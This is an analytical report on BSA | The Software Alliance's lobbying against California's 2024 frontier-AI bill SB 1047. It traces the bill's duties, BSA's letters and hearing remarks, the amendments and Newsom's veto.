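# BSA | The Software Alliance's opposition to California's SB 1047 in 2024

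## What was SB 1047, and what did BSA do about it?

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have put safety duties on the companies that develop the largest artificial intelligence models. Its full title was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act; "frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote the bill, both houses of the legislature passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

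Much of the organised opposition came from business groups, including BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade association for companies that sell software to other businesses. BSA registered as "oppose unless amended", which stops short of outright opposition. Its known public record on the bill consists of two letters, one sentence at a hearing and a paragraph in a blog post.

### What the bill required in June 2024

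The bill's text kept changing, but June matters most here because BSA wrote its longer letter and took its formal position that month. The fullest official account of the June text is the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 18 June. It sets out the bill with the changes the committee wanted, which Wiener accepted at the hearing.

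The duties applied to "covered models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, where the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company could also create a new covered model by fine-tuning an existing one (training it further on extra data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Whoever did the original training, or fine-tuning on that scale, was the "developer" and carried the duties. The committee staff estimated that the most advanced models of the day had used about a tenth of the 10^26 threshold, so the bill was aimed at the next generation. From 2027 a new state office could change the computing thresholds, but only the legislature could change the $100 million figure, apart from a yearly adjustment for inflation.

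The bill also applied to "covered model derivatives", which included exact copies of a covered model, copies with lighter fine-tuning and copies combined with other software. The original developer kept some responsibility for these derivatives, and much of BSA's argument against the bill was about that responsibility.

The point of all this was to prevent "critical harms", and the bar for those was high:

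- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same scale of harm from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a serious or violent felony if a human did it;
- other harms to public safety of comparable gravity.

Harm from information that anyone could already find in public did not count.

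Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model and any derivatives the developer controlled. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol and give the state a copy. The protocol had to provide reasonable assurance that the model and its derivatives would not pose an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. It also had to specify the tests that would show this and when the developer would shut the model down.

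The bill's second set of duties applied before the developer used or released the model. The developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing a critical harm, put reasonable safeguards in place and, as far as reasonably possible, make sure the model's actions could be traced to it. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model. From 2028, release would also have required a certificate from an accredited outside auditor.

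The bill required a senior officer of the company to certify compliance every year after a model's release, under penalty of perjury. Developers had 72 hours to report a "safety incident", which meant an event that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm and involved stolen model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), the failure of important controls, or a model acting without a user's request. Operators of large computing clusters had separate duties, mainly to know which customers were buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

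The reports and certifications would go to the Frontier Model Division, a new office under a five-member board. The Division would also issue guidance, accredit auditors and advise the Attorney General, who alone could sue under the bill. The Attorney General could seek damages for people harmed and court orders, including orders to shut down or delete a model. Civil penalties could reach 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

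BSA wrote its letters about earlier drafts of the bill. The April draft relied on a "positive safety determination", a developer's finding that it could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability" in a model. This was then the bill's term for a model's capacity to enable the harms the bill aimed to prevent. By 5 June the determination had become a "limited duty exemption", which freed developers from most of the duties if they could give reasonable assurance, before training, that a model had no hazardous capability. The committee's amendments removed the exemption, moved the Frontier Model Division out of the state's Department of Technology, and made outside audits compulsory.

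### From introduction to veto

A little under eight months passed between the bill's introduction and its veto. The dates and votes below come from FastDemocracy's legislative tracking page for the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

| Date in 2024 | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill | |
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9–0 |
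| 21 May | Full Senate | 32–1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8–0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11–3 |
| 28 August | Full Assembly | 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate accepts the Assembly's amendments | 30–9 |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes the bill | |

The bill passed every vote by a wide margin, but opposition in the Senate grew from one vote in May to nine in August. Legislators amended it ten times, five times in each house, between its introduction in February and the Assembly's vote in late August. After the veto, Newsom convened a working group to draft a policy framework for frontier models, according to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of Wiener's follow-up bill.

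### Whom BSA represented

BSA represents what it calls the enterprise software industry and says it is active in more than 20 markets in the United States, Europe and Asia (BSA, 2024). Its members mostly sell tools that other companies use, such as design software, databases, payroll systems and video-calling software.

Both of BSA's letters on SB 1047 list members in a footnote. On 1 April BSA (2024) named 39 companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Salesforce. On 11 June BSA (2024) named the same 39 plus OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Cohere, which builds language models for businesses.

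The footnotes don't give members' joining dates or reasons for joining, and neither letter ties a particular argument to a particular member. But the lists do show how BSA's membership overlapped with the bill's likely targets. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047*, the staff analysis for the April hearing, gave OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Google's Gemini Ultra as examples of frontier models. Anthropic and Google are on neither of BSA's lists, but OpenAI is on the second. So by June BSA represented at least one frontier company, alongside dozens that mainly sold software to other firms.

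### The two letters

BSA's first letter went to Senator Thomas Umberg, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, on 1 April, the day before that committee heard the bill. Meghan Pensyl, a policy director at BSA, signed it and copied in Wiener and the committee's members. BSA said it appreciated the bill's intent and asked for four changes. Together, these would have made SB 1047 a law about risky uses of AI rather than about large models.

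The word "oppose" does not appear in the letter, and BSA is not among the nine organisations that the Senate Judiciary Committee listed as opponents. BSA's absence from that list is weak evidence of its stance, though, because FastDemocracy dates the analysis to 29 March, three days before BSA wrote.

Pensyl also sent the second letter, on 11 June, to Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee. BSA (2024) listed it on its website as a "government submission". It was longer and more critical than the first, raising six concerns and warning that the bill risked "stifling, if not eliminating" the development of frontier models in California. It also thanked the drafters for a recent change that eased the shutdown rule for open-source models, which anyone may download and modify. Like the first letter, it did not use the word "oppose".

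### The hearing on 18 June

A week later, two sources labelled BSA's position "Oppose Unless Amended". One was the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which listed organisations' positions on the bill at the end of its analysis. It placed nineteen organisations under "Opposition" and two under "Oppose Unless Amended": BSA and California Life Sciences, a trade group for the state's life sciences companies.

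A group that registers this way opposes the bill as written but says that changes could end its opposition. This is a recognised bargaining position in Sacramento, and groups do withdraw their opposition when they get the changes they want. On 2 July, for example, three labour groups told the Assembly Judiciary Committee that they were dropping their opposition to a transit oversight bill because of new amendments. Readers can't tell from the label which changes would be enough, and for BSA the two letters are the only guide.

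The other source is the hearing transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). Each side had two main witnesses with two minutes apiece, and everyone else could give only a name, an organisation and a position. Abigail Wilson, who spoke for BSA in the second group, gave her name and BSA's and added only "respectfully opposed unless amended." The format explains her brevity, although the speaker for California Life Sciences also mentioned that his group wanted an exemption for its own field.

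Two witnesses from outside BSA gave the main testimony against the bill. Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), the state's largest business lobby, said it strongly opposed the bill. The other witness, who ran a weather-forecasting company in San Diego, conceded that the bill would not cover the company's current model but feared that rules for the biggest developers would hurt the small firms that build on those developers' work.

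Members asked mostly about cost and timing. Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin asked what testing for catastrophic dangers involved. Chris Painter answered for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and took no position on the bill. Painter's impression was that such tests took weeks rather than months and cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and a few million, or a single-digit percentage of a $100 million training run. That estimate did not include the cost of the audits, certifications and legal exposure.

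Bauer-Kahan then asked why companies objected to duties that, as she read them, were lighter than those in the European Union's AI Act. Daylami replied that CalChamber had not had time to compare the two, but had heard that California went further in some respects. BSA had made the same argument in its letter to Bauer-Kahan seven days earlier, but neither she nor Daylami mentioned the letter in the exchange.

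Lack of time was a common complaint, because the committee's rewrite was large and very new. Daylami was still reviewing it. Joe Patterson, the committee's Republican vice chair, wanted to hear more from the people the bill would affect and said he was not committing to oppose it. BSA had written its letter about the previous draft, and Wilson's one sentence does not show whether BSA had yet formed a view of the new one.

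The bill had five votes when the committee moved on, and Bauer-Kahan left the roll open for absent members. The final count in Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024) was eight in favour and none against. The three Republicans, including Patterson, did not vote.

### After June

Two weeks later the bill came before the Assembly Judiciary Committee, which was to consider liability, a subject on which BSA had much to say. CalChamber testified again. TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and several other trade groups also spoke, and California Life Sciences repeated its "opposed unless amended" position. BSA is not among the speakers against the bill in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024).

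In late August, as the session closed, BSA was campaigning in public against a different AI bill, AB 2930, Bauer-Kahan's proposal on the use of AI in consequential decisions about people. On 27 August, the day before the Assembly passed SB 1047, BSA issued a press statement opposing AB 2930 unless amended and sent state senators a "floor alert", a short appeal to members before a vote. BSA used the phrase "unless amended" in its own headline on AB 2930, but for SB 1047 the phrase appears only in the committee's register and in Wilson's sentence.

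BSA commented on SB 1047 again on 17 September, eight days after the bill had reached Newsom's desk. In a post on BSA's blog, Heather Curry, who leads its work in the states, discussed three AI bills awaiting the governor's decision, with one paragraph on SB 1047. She called the bill's approach "complex and unworkable" and repeated that it would blur the responsibilities of different companies. But BSA (2024) did not ask for a veto, and Curry ended the post by thanking Newsom for considering the bills carefully. No other BSA letter, testimony or statement on SB 1047 has surfaced, whether from the July hearing, the August amendments or the period after the veto.

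## What were BSA's objections, and how well do they hold up?

In an April letter, BSA asked for a different kind of law. In a June letter, it mostly listed the bill's faults, and many of those criticisms were accurate. The argument behind both letters, that California should regulate risky uses of AI rather than the models themselves, is weaker because it hardly addresses the harms Wiener wrote SB 1047 to prevent.

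### From four requests to six objections

In its April letter BSA asked for four changes:

- The bill should apply to high-risk uses of AI, particularly systems that determine whether a person can get housing, a job, credit, education, health care or insurance.
- Companies should have to run risk management programs and carry out impact assessments for those uses. In an impact assessment, a company identifies what could go wrong with a system, estimates how serious it would be and records what it has done about it.
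- The law should give separate duties to developers, which build AI systems, and deployers, which put them to use.
- Enforcement should be clear and consistent. BSA said it would support enforcement by the Attorney General alone, provided the law focused on high-risk uses and separated the two roles.

BSA's first three requests would have replaced most of the bill. The fourth was close to what the bill already did, since only the Attorney General could sue under it. BSA also asked legislators to delete the duty to report safety incidents.

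The June letter is organised around complaints. BSA objected that the bill:

- regulated a single technology instead of high-risk uses;
- was too prescriptive and complex;
- offered an exemption that nobody could use;
- blurred the roles of developers and deployers;
- set vague and unworkable rules for reporting incidents;
- created an agency with a broad and vague mandate.

In this letter, BSA no longer asked for mandatory risk management programs or impact assessments. It explicitly recommended only that the bill encourage companies to adopt effective safety practices and that legislators keep the recent change to the shutdown rule for open-source models. BSA gave legislators who wanted to end its opposition many faults to fix but almost no replacement wording.

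### Risky uses or powerful models

BSA pointed out that the same model might help run a hospital or suggest a recipe, and that these uses carry different risks. It argued that a law covering the model regardless of its use ignores this difference. BSA described the bill's approach correctly. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* called SB 1047 the clearest example of regulating models, in a year when most of the roughly 600 state AI bills dealt with uses and outputs.

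But BSA's list of high-risk uses has little to do with the bill's list of harms. Someone could ask a general-purpose chatbot for help making a biological weapon, but no company deploys a model for that purpose, so none would write an impact assessment for it. The danger comes from what the model can do for anyone with access to it, and it is no smaller if most customers use it harmlessly. California could have passed a law on loans and hiring alongside SB 1047, but that law would not have addressed the harms that SB 1047 covered.

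*SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis for the April hearing, sets out Wiener's case for using computing power as the test. A model's average performance rises predictably with the computing power used to train it. According to Wiener, safety tests had found no hazardous capabilities in current models, but had found warning signs that much larger ones might have them. On this view, crossing the threshold means that a developer should start testing a model, not that the model is dangerous. The threshold is still a crude measure. Even the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, who favoured the bill, accepted that models above the threshold might turn out to be harmless.

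BSA also feared that the bill would conflict with other efforts to govern frontier models, including President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report to the federal government. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff thought the bill broadly matched that order, which used the same computing threshold. They also noted that seven companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to have their systems tested before release, partly by independent experts. Two of the seven, Microsoft and OpenAI, were BSA members by June 2024. A voluntary promise is much less burdensome than a legal duty backed by penalties, but BSA could hardly call testing before release unreasonable in itself when two of its members had agreed to it.

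### How demanding were the duties?

BSA had good grounds for calling the bill prescriptive. The 5 June text, the version BSA was writing about, set ten numbered duties that a developer without an exemption had to meet before training a covered model. One was to implement all "covered guidance". This meant industry best practices plus guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (a federal agency) and California's Frontier Model Division, which did not yet exist.

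The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff shared some of this concern. They called the language of the March draft "arguably overly vague" and noted how many of its standards depended on what was "reasonable". Wiener had deliberately left the guidance open because the field was changing too fast to set the details in law, but he promised to keep working on the wording.

BSA exaggerated at one point in its letter to Bauer-Kahan, saying that developers would have to "guarantee" that nobody else would use their model to create a hazardous one. The 5 June text required "reasonable assurance", which it defined as short of full or practical certainty. Developers could also meet the requirement by showing that their safeguards would prevent an unreasonable risk of critical harm. BSA used the correct term elsewhere in the letter.

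BSA claimed that SB 1047's duties "far exceed" those in the European Union's AI Act. It cited Article 55 of the Act, which by BSA's account requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic" risks to evaluate the models, assess and mitigate those risks, document serious incidents and keep the models secure. SB 1047 had a counterpart to each requirement. It also required a shutdown capability and yearly certification under penalty of perjury, and it barred developers from training or releasing a model that still posed an unreasonable risk. BSA's summary of Article 55 includes none of these additional requirements, so by that summary SB 1047's duties were heavier.

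But SB 1047's requirements would have fallen on fewer companies than the EU's. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 computing operations, while SB 1047's threshold was ten times higher, at 10^26, and the bill also had a $100 million cost test. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would face the EU's duties for systemic-risk models but none of California's. BSA called the two thresholds "similar", and the Assembly committee's staff just as loosely called the EU's "comparable". BSA mentioned that SB 1047 asked more of developers than the EU did, but not that it applied to far fewer models.

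### The exemption, and whether developers could train at all

BSA raised its most serious objection in April, when the bill required developers to assess, before any training, whether they could make a positive safety determination, a finding that ruled out a hazardous capability. BSA wrote that this section precluded the training a developer would use to assess a model's risks. If so, developers would have had to establish that a model was safe before training it, even though they needed to train it to find out.

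BSA's claim was wrong except in one case. The CalChamber-led coalition had already raised the same objection, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff had answered it before BSA wrote. A developer had to determine *whether* it could make the finding, and the staff expected that most could not. Those developers could still start training once they had put the bill's safeguards in place. The bill barred developers from starting only if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

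Two weeks later, legislators made this clearer in the bill's 16 April text. They renamed the finding a "limited duty exemption" and changed "shall" to "may", so that a developer could choose whether to seek one. In its June letter, BSA did not repeat the claim that the bill precluded training, but it doubted that any covered model could qualify for the exemption.

BSA objected to how the bill defined a hazardous capability. It thought the definition left unclear what it meant for a model to "enable" a harm, and how a developer could show that the harm would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without the model. It also said the damage thresholds were hard to measure against. Finally, BSA objected that developers would have to vouch for what other people could do with their models, because the definition included abilities that appeared only after outside experts had modified a model.

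These are fair questions, but BSA left out the easier ways to qualify. Under the 5 June text, a developer could claim the exemption for a model no more capable than one already exempt, or than a smaller model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that a developer could use this comparison before its model existed. Developers could also claim the exemption after testing a finished model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, argued that the exemption had worked very well for models behind the frontier and that critics had deliberately misrepresented it.

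None of this would have helped the first company to train a model more capable than any before it, because it would have had nothing to compare the model with. The company would have had to meet all the duties at least until it could run tests. The Assembly committee's staff also found it confusing to ask for an assessment of a model "before it exists". BSA was right that the exemption offered little to companies training the most capable models, but wrong to suggest that it might be useless to everyone.

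### Developers and deployers

The distinction between developers and deployers is BSA's main contribution to the debate, and it works well for the kind of case BSA had in mind. In April BSA gave the example of a bank that uses an AI system to decide on loans. The company that built the system knows what data it was trained on, but not who applies to the bank or what happens to them. The bank knows whether its staff review the system's decisions, what customers complain about and whether it is using the system as intended. If the system treats some applicants unfairly, each company can explain and fix part of the problem, so a law that put every duty on the developer would leave out the bank's part.

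A person who wants help with a weapon may use the developer's own chatbot, in which case there is no separate deployer, or another firm's product built on the model, such as a customer service assistant. That firm can add filters and watch for abuse, but it did not decide what the model learned and may have no expertise in weapons. If someone steals the model's weights, there is no deployer to add filters. Before release, only the developer can test the model or invite others to do so.

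OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the US Senate, in testimony that the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted, that the company spent more than six months evaluating, testing and improving GPT-4 before release. Outside experts had probed the model for problems that included information on conventional and unconventional weapons. This is hard to reconcile with BSA's claim in April that whether a model has hazardous capabilities "will largely depend" on how a deployer uses it. Deployment affects how likely someone is to misuse a model, but a developer can learn a good deal about what the model can do before anyone deploys it.

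BSA had a stronger case on models that other companies had modified. Under the 5 June text, the original developer kept some responsibility for a fine-tuned copy unless the fine-tuning took more than 25 percent of the computing power of the original training. The Assembly committee's staff proposed a limit of 3 × 10^25 operations, almost a third of the threshold for a covered model, but doubted that a developer could guarantee safety for any amount of fine-tuning up to that limit. According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). OpenAI said that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the staff put at roughly 200,000 tokens. That is about one 65-millionth of GPT-4's training data, so a model could change a great deal long before the original developer stopped being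 responsible for it.

Supporters can partly answer this objection, because the bill required developers to explain how their tests accounted for fine-tuning by experts trying to bring out dangerous abilities. A developer can do such fine-tuning on its own model before release, although it cannot foresee every change others might make. For modified models, the bill's other duties were mostly to take "reasonable" precautions, so how much BSA's objection matters depends on how strictly the Attorney General and the courts would have interpreted "reasonable."

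BSA listed shutdown among the duties that held developers responsible for uses beyond their control, but it was a poorer example because the 5 June text limited a full shutdown to copies held by the developer or by the operator of a computing cluster. The mention of cluster operators left some doubt about copies that other companies ran in the cloud. For open-source models, BSA itself welcomed the new wording, since developers cannot control a model that anyone can download. That lack of control also counts against BSA's objection, because a developer that can do nothing after release has more reason to test carefully beforehand.

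BSA was right that the bill gave deployers no duties of their own. The definition of "developer" excluded companies that built applications on other people's models, and Wiener said such companies would have "zero new duties". BSA's preferred law would have regulated many more businesses than SB 1047, though to address different harms.

### Incident reports

To illustrate its complaint about incident reporting, BSA described an employee who briefly gains access to a model's weights through a clerical error and changes nothing. BSA correctly said that the company would have to report this to the state within 72 hours. The 5 June text listed several kinds of safety incident. A model acting without a user's request counted only if it materially increased the risk, but unauthorised access to the weights counted regardless of risk, unless the model had an exemption. BSA also noted that the text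 did not define a "critical failure" of controls.

The example soon went out of date. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended the bill for the 18 June hearing, limiting safety incidents to events that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

Whether the 72-hour deadline was too short is more a matter of judgement. BSA argued that companies rarely understand an incident fully within three days and would have to divert staff from the response to write reports. This is plausible, but a first notice need not be a full account, and the bill left the form of the report to the Frontier Model Division. A report is also most useful to a government while the incident is still going on. Wiener's successor bill, SB 53, allowed 15 days in the version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in 2025.

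### The new agency

BSA told Bauer-Kahan that a new agency would enforce the bill, but the bill gave that job to the Attorney General. BSA was right that the Frontier Model Division would have had real power. Developers would have had to follow its guidance, and their safety protocols would have had to meet any further criteria it set. BSA also questioned placing the division in the Department of Technology, because the department mainly dealt with the state government's own technology.

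BSA had two objections to the yearly certifications. First, it called the penalty of perjury disproportionate given how unclear the requirements were. Perjury means knowingly swearing to something false, so an honest misreading of the rules would not be a crime, but an executive might still hesitate to sign. Second, BSA objected that developers had to describe how their safety protocols might fall short, which could show attackers which weaknesses to exploit. The Division would have published only summaries of these reports, so attackers would have needed a leak or a careless summary, though the state would still have held documents valuable to them.

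### What BSA did with bills about high-risk uses

While BSA was asking for SB 1047 to regulate uses of AI, another bill already took that approach. AB 2930, Bauer-Kahan's bill on consequential decisions, defined developers and deployers separately and required both to carry out assessments and run governance programs. Only public authorities could sue under it. The bill closely matched the law BSA had described to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

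On 9 April, eight days after its first letter on SB 1047, BSA (2024) told Bauer-Kahan that the bill "aligns well" with its own framework for managing AI risk. The letter is largely supportive and does not use the word "oppose", but it asks for many changes. The most important was a narrower definition of a consequential decision. BSA feared that the draft would cover software that books medical appointments or schedules shifts for fast-food workers. It wanted the bill to cover only decisions that determine whether a person is eligible for an important service and that result in the person getting or being refused it.

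BSA also wanted the Attorney General to be the only enforcer, two years for companies to prepare, and no liability for perjury. The bill separated the roles of developer and deployer, but BSA thought it gave developers one duty that belonged to deployers. Developers had to summarise the personal data a tool would process, which usually only the deployer would know. Unlike the June letter on SB 1047, this letter offered replacement wording for several clauses.

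That letter is also the best guide to why BSA announced in late August that it opposed AB 2930 unless legislators amended it, although BSA wrote the letter more than four months earlier. Jenkins (2024) reported BSA's opposition for Pluribus News in *BSA Opposes California AI Bill, Requests Amendments*, but did not report its reasons.

BSA took a similar position on AB 1018, Bauer-Kahan's successor bill. In August 2025, it headed its letter "OPPOSE" but explained that it opposed the bill unless legislators made it more workable (BSA, 2025). It objected to a scope that included "mundane uses of software", compulsory outside audits, requirements that developers know how deployers used their systems, and enforcement by consumers as well as several authorities.

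BSA's opposition to both SB 1047 and AB 2930 looks more like a dispute over how to draft a workable law than an inconsistency. BSA asked for much the same things each time: a narrow scope, duties that fit each company's role and a single enforcer. A group can sincerely want a law on high-risk uses and still reject a particular version of it. But BSA's conduct weakens its advice on SB 1047, because legislators who followed that advice would have ended up with something like AB 2930, which BSA also opposed.

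## Did the amendments meet BSA's objections, and did the veto adopt its argument?

Legislators fixed several of the specific faults that BSA listed in June 2024, but they did little to address its two main objections. SB 1047 still regulated models rather than uses and gave deployers no duties. Newsom's veto message overlaps with the first objection, but many other opponents had also raised it, and a year later Newsom signed a law open to the same criticism.

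### From the June letter to the enrolled bill

Legislators amended SB 1047 four more times after BSA's letter of 11 June. The most important changes came in the Assembly privacy committee's rewrite that month and in Wiener's amendments of 15 August. The table compares BSA's June complaints (BSA, 2024) with the enrolled bill, the final text sent to the governor (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024).

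| BSA's complaint in June | The enrolled bill | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Regulates models, not high-risk uses | Kept the computing and cost thresholds | Unmet |
| Duties too prescriptive | Softer legal standard, but yearly outside audits | Partly met |
| Limited duty exemption unworkable | No exemption at all | Made worse |
| Vague definition of dangerous capabilities | Clearer wording, same damage thresholds | Partly met |
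| Developers answer for models that others modify | Narrower responsibility | Partly met |
| Blurs developers and deployers | No duties for deployers | Unmet |
| Shutdown rule should allow for open-source models | Shutdown only of models the developer controls | Met |
| Harmless events count as safety incidents | Only events that demonstrably raise the risk of critical harm | Met |
| 72 hours too short for incident reports | Same deadline | Unmet |
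| New agency with binding guidance | No Frontier Model Division, but a board remained | Partly met |
| Department of Technology unsuited to the job | Board independent of that department | Met |
| Certification under penalty of perjury | No perjury clause | Met |
| Developers must describe their protocols' weaknesses | Same requirement | Unmet |

Of BSA's complaints, the one about the exemption most clearly backfired. BSA had called the exemption unworkable, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection responded by deleting it. Committee staff reasoned that the bill treated all models above the computing threshold as risky, so it made little sense to excuse some of them. Companies with models less advanced than the leading ones had the best chance of qualifying, and they lost a way to avoid most of the bill's duties.

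The committee also deleted wording limiting the bill to harms that would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without a covered model. BSA had called this wording unclear, but the committee removed it to make the bill broader. Its staff gave the example of a robot that goes on a stabbing spree, whose maker might have escaped the bill by arguing that anyone can pick up a knife. The new wording excluded only harm from information that people could find elsewhere. Later changes narrowed which harms counted. A model had to cause a harm or "materially enable" it, and a cyberattack counted only if the model carried it out or gave precise instructions for it.

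### Lighter duties, but more auditing

BSA had objected to a rule that barred developers from starting to train a model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The committee removed that rule in June. Under the enrolled bill, a developer could train and test such a model but could not release it or use it for other purposes. This largely addressed BSA's concern that the bill would discourage thorough training.

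The committee also amended the bill so that developers only had to consider official guidance. The 5 June text had required them to implement all of it.

In August the legal standard changed as well. Developers no longer had to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models would not pose unreasonable risks and instead had to "take reasonable care" to avoid producing such models, as MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* explains. The enrolled bill listed what a court should weigh in judging that care:

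- the quality of the developer's safety protocol;
- whether the developer had followed it;
- how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks.

The list left courts plenty of discretion but gave companies a better idea of what they would have to defend. Developers also gained some flexibility over testing. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, they would record their specific tests before releasing a model instead of naming them before training it.

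The amendments added compulsory outside audits, which BSA probably saw as a step backwards, given its opposition to them in other bills. BSA did not discuss such audits in its 2024 letters on SB 1047, written before the bill required them. The committee added the requirement in June, with audits starting in 2028. The enrolled bill moved the start to January 2026, a year before the state's deadline for issuing auditing rules, so auditors might have had only the profession's "best practices" to work from during that year.

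### Modified models and deployers

It is hard to tell whether the August amendments met BSA's strongest complaint, which concerned models that other companies had modified. The enrolled bill made a company that fine-tuned a covered model responsible for the result if the company used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on computing. With fewer operations, the fine-tuned copy could count as a covered model derivative, which left some responsibility with the original developer.

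But the definition of a derivative also included the $10 million figure. Read literally, it covered a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Most fine-tuning costs far less, so the original developer would have had no direct duties over most fine-tuned copies, unless someone had also combined them with other software. Legislators may not have meant to go so far, since cheap fine-tuning had worried the committee's staff in June.

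Even on the literal reading, developers' safety protocols would have had to describe in detail how they tested for the risks of later modifications by others, however little those modifications cost. But developers did gain two new protections. The bill excluded harms that their own creation, storage, use or release of a model had not caused or materially enabled. It also excluded harms from a model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed to them.

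BSA wanted the law to divide responsibility between developers and deployers, but the amendments gave deployers no duties. The enrolled bill also voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability to customers in exchange for access to its products, which stopped developers from arranging part of that division themselves.

### What replaced the Frontier Model Division

News coverage of the August amendments, including in the Los Angeles Times (2024), emphasized the removal of the Frontier Model Division and the perjury penalty. Removing the division was a smaller change than it sounds, because the state's Government Operations Agency, which already existed, took over updating the computing thresholds, writing rules for auditors and issuing safety guidance. The Board of Frontier Models remained, grew from five members to nine and had to approve those rules and guidance.

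The agency's guidance had to be consistent with that of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that was developing guidance on AI risks. This reduced the risk of conflicting standards, a concern BSA had raised in both letters.

BSA clearly gained from one amendment, under which a senior officer still had to sign a yearly statement of compliance, but no longer under penalty of perjury. The statement still had to assess how the safety protocol might fall short, and BSA feared that this assessment would help attackers. The enrolled bill exempted safety protocols and audit reports from public records requests, but not these statements, though other exemptions in California law might have protected them.

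MultiState noted that the August amendments also focused liability on harm that had already happened. The Attorney General could still ask a court for an order against a developer, but the penalties based on training costs applied only if a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. BSA had not asked for this change in either letter.

### Who can take credit for the changes?

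No known source credits BSA with any of these amendments. The committee's staff quoted CalChamber when explaining the June changes to the exemption and the shutdown rule, and mentioned BSA only in the list of registered positions.

The amendment closest to a BSA request changed the definition of a developer. In April, BSA (2024) asked legislators to narrow the definition by striking the words "or otherwise has responsibility for an artificial intelligence model". The committee's rewrite dropped those words, but the staff gave a different reason for rewriting the definition. They wanted to close a loophole, because its list of exceptions might have let a company escape the bill by training a model on its own computing cluster.

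The August amendments were also credited to industry in general. Wiener said that they had addressed "core concerns from industry leaders", according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). Bustamante (2024), in *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*, attributed them to "industry advice". BSA was part of that industry, but so were CalChamber's coalition and Anthropic, which had sought its own changes.

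### What BSA wrote in September

BSA's only known comment on the final text of the bill is a blog post from 17 September. In it, Curry made two criticisms. Her criticism that the bill would blur the roles of different companies is clearly about the final text. She also said the bill's approach was unworkable, but she presented this as something BSA had warned of "earlier this year", so it may not be about the final text.

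BSA had good reason to keep that criticism, since the amendments did little to change the division of roles. Curry did not mention the amendments or repeat the complaints about perjury and the exemption, which no longer applied. Her language was milder than in June, when BSA warned that the bill might eliminate frontier development in California.

BSA did not ask for a veto, whereas the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) headed its letter to Newsom "REQUEST FOR VETO". BSA presumably did not want Newsom to sign a bill it considered unworkable, but Curry did not say so.

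### How close was the veto message to BSA's argument?

Newsom's main complaint about how the bill worked was very close to BSA's. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He thought it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. BSA had made this point in both letters, and its version and Newsom's share a weakness, since neither addresses how people could misuse a model.

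But Newsom also made an argument that appears in neither of BSA's letters. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so, and that a law aimed only at the largest models could therefore give the public "a false sense of security".

This argument is in tension with the first. BSA complained that the bill covered too many harmless uses, while Newsom's point about small models implies that it covered too few dangerous models. The obvious way to cover those models would be to test models of any size for dangerous abilities, but that would subject many more developers to the kind of regulation BSA opposed.

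Newsom differed from BSA in other ways too. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, but that any such law must be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. BSA's letters put more weight on avoiding conflict with federal and international efforts. Newsom did not mention most of what BSA had covered in June, including incident deadlines, yearly certifications and responsibility for modified models.

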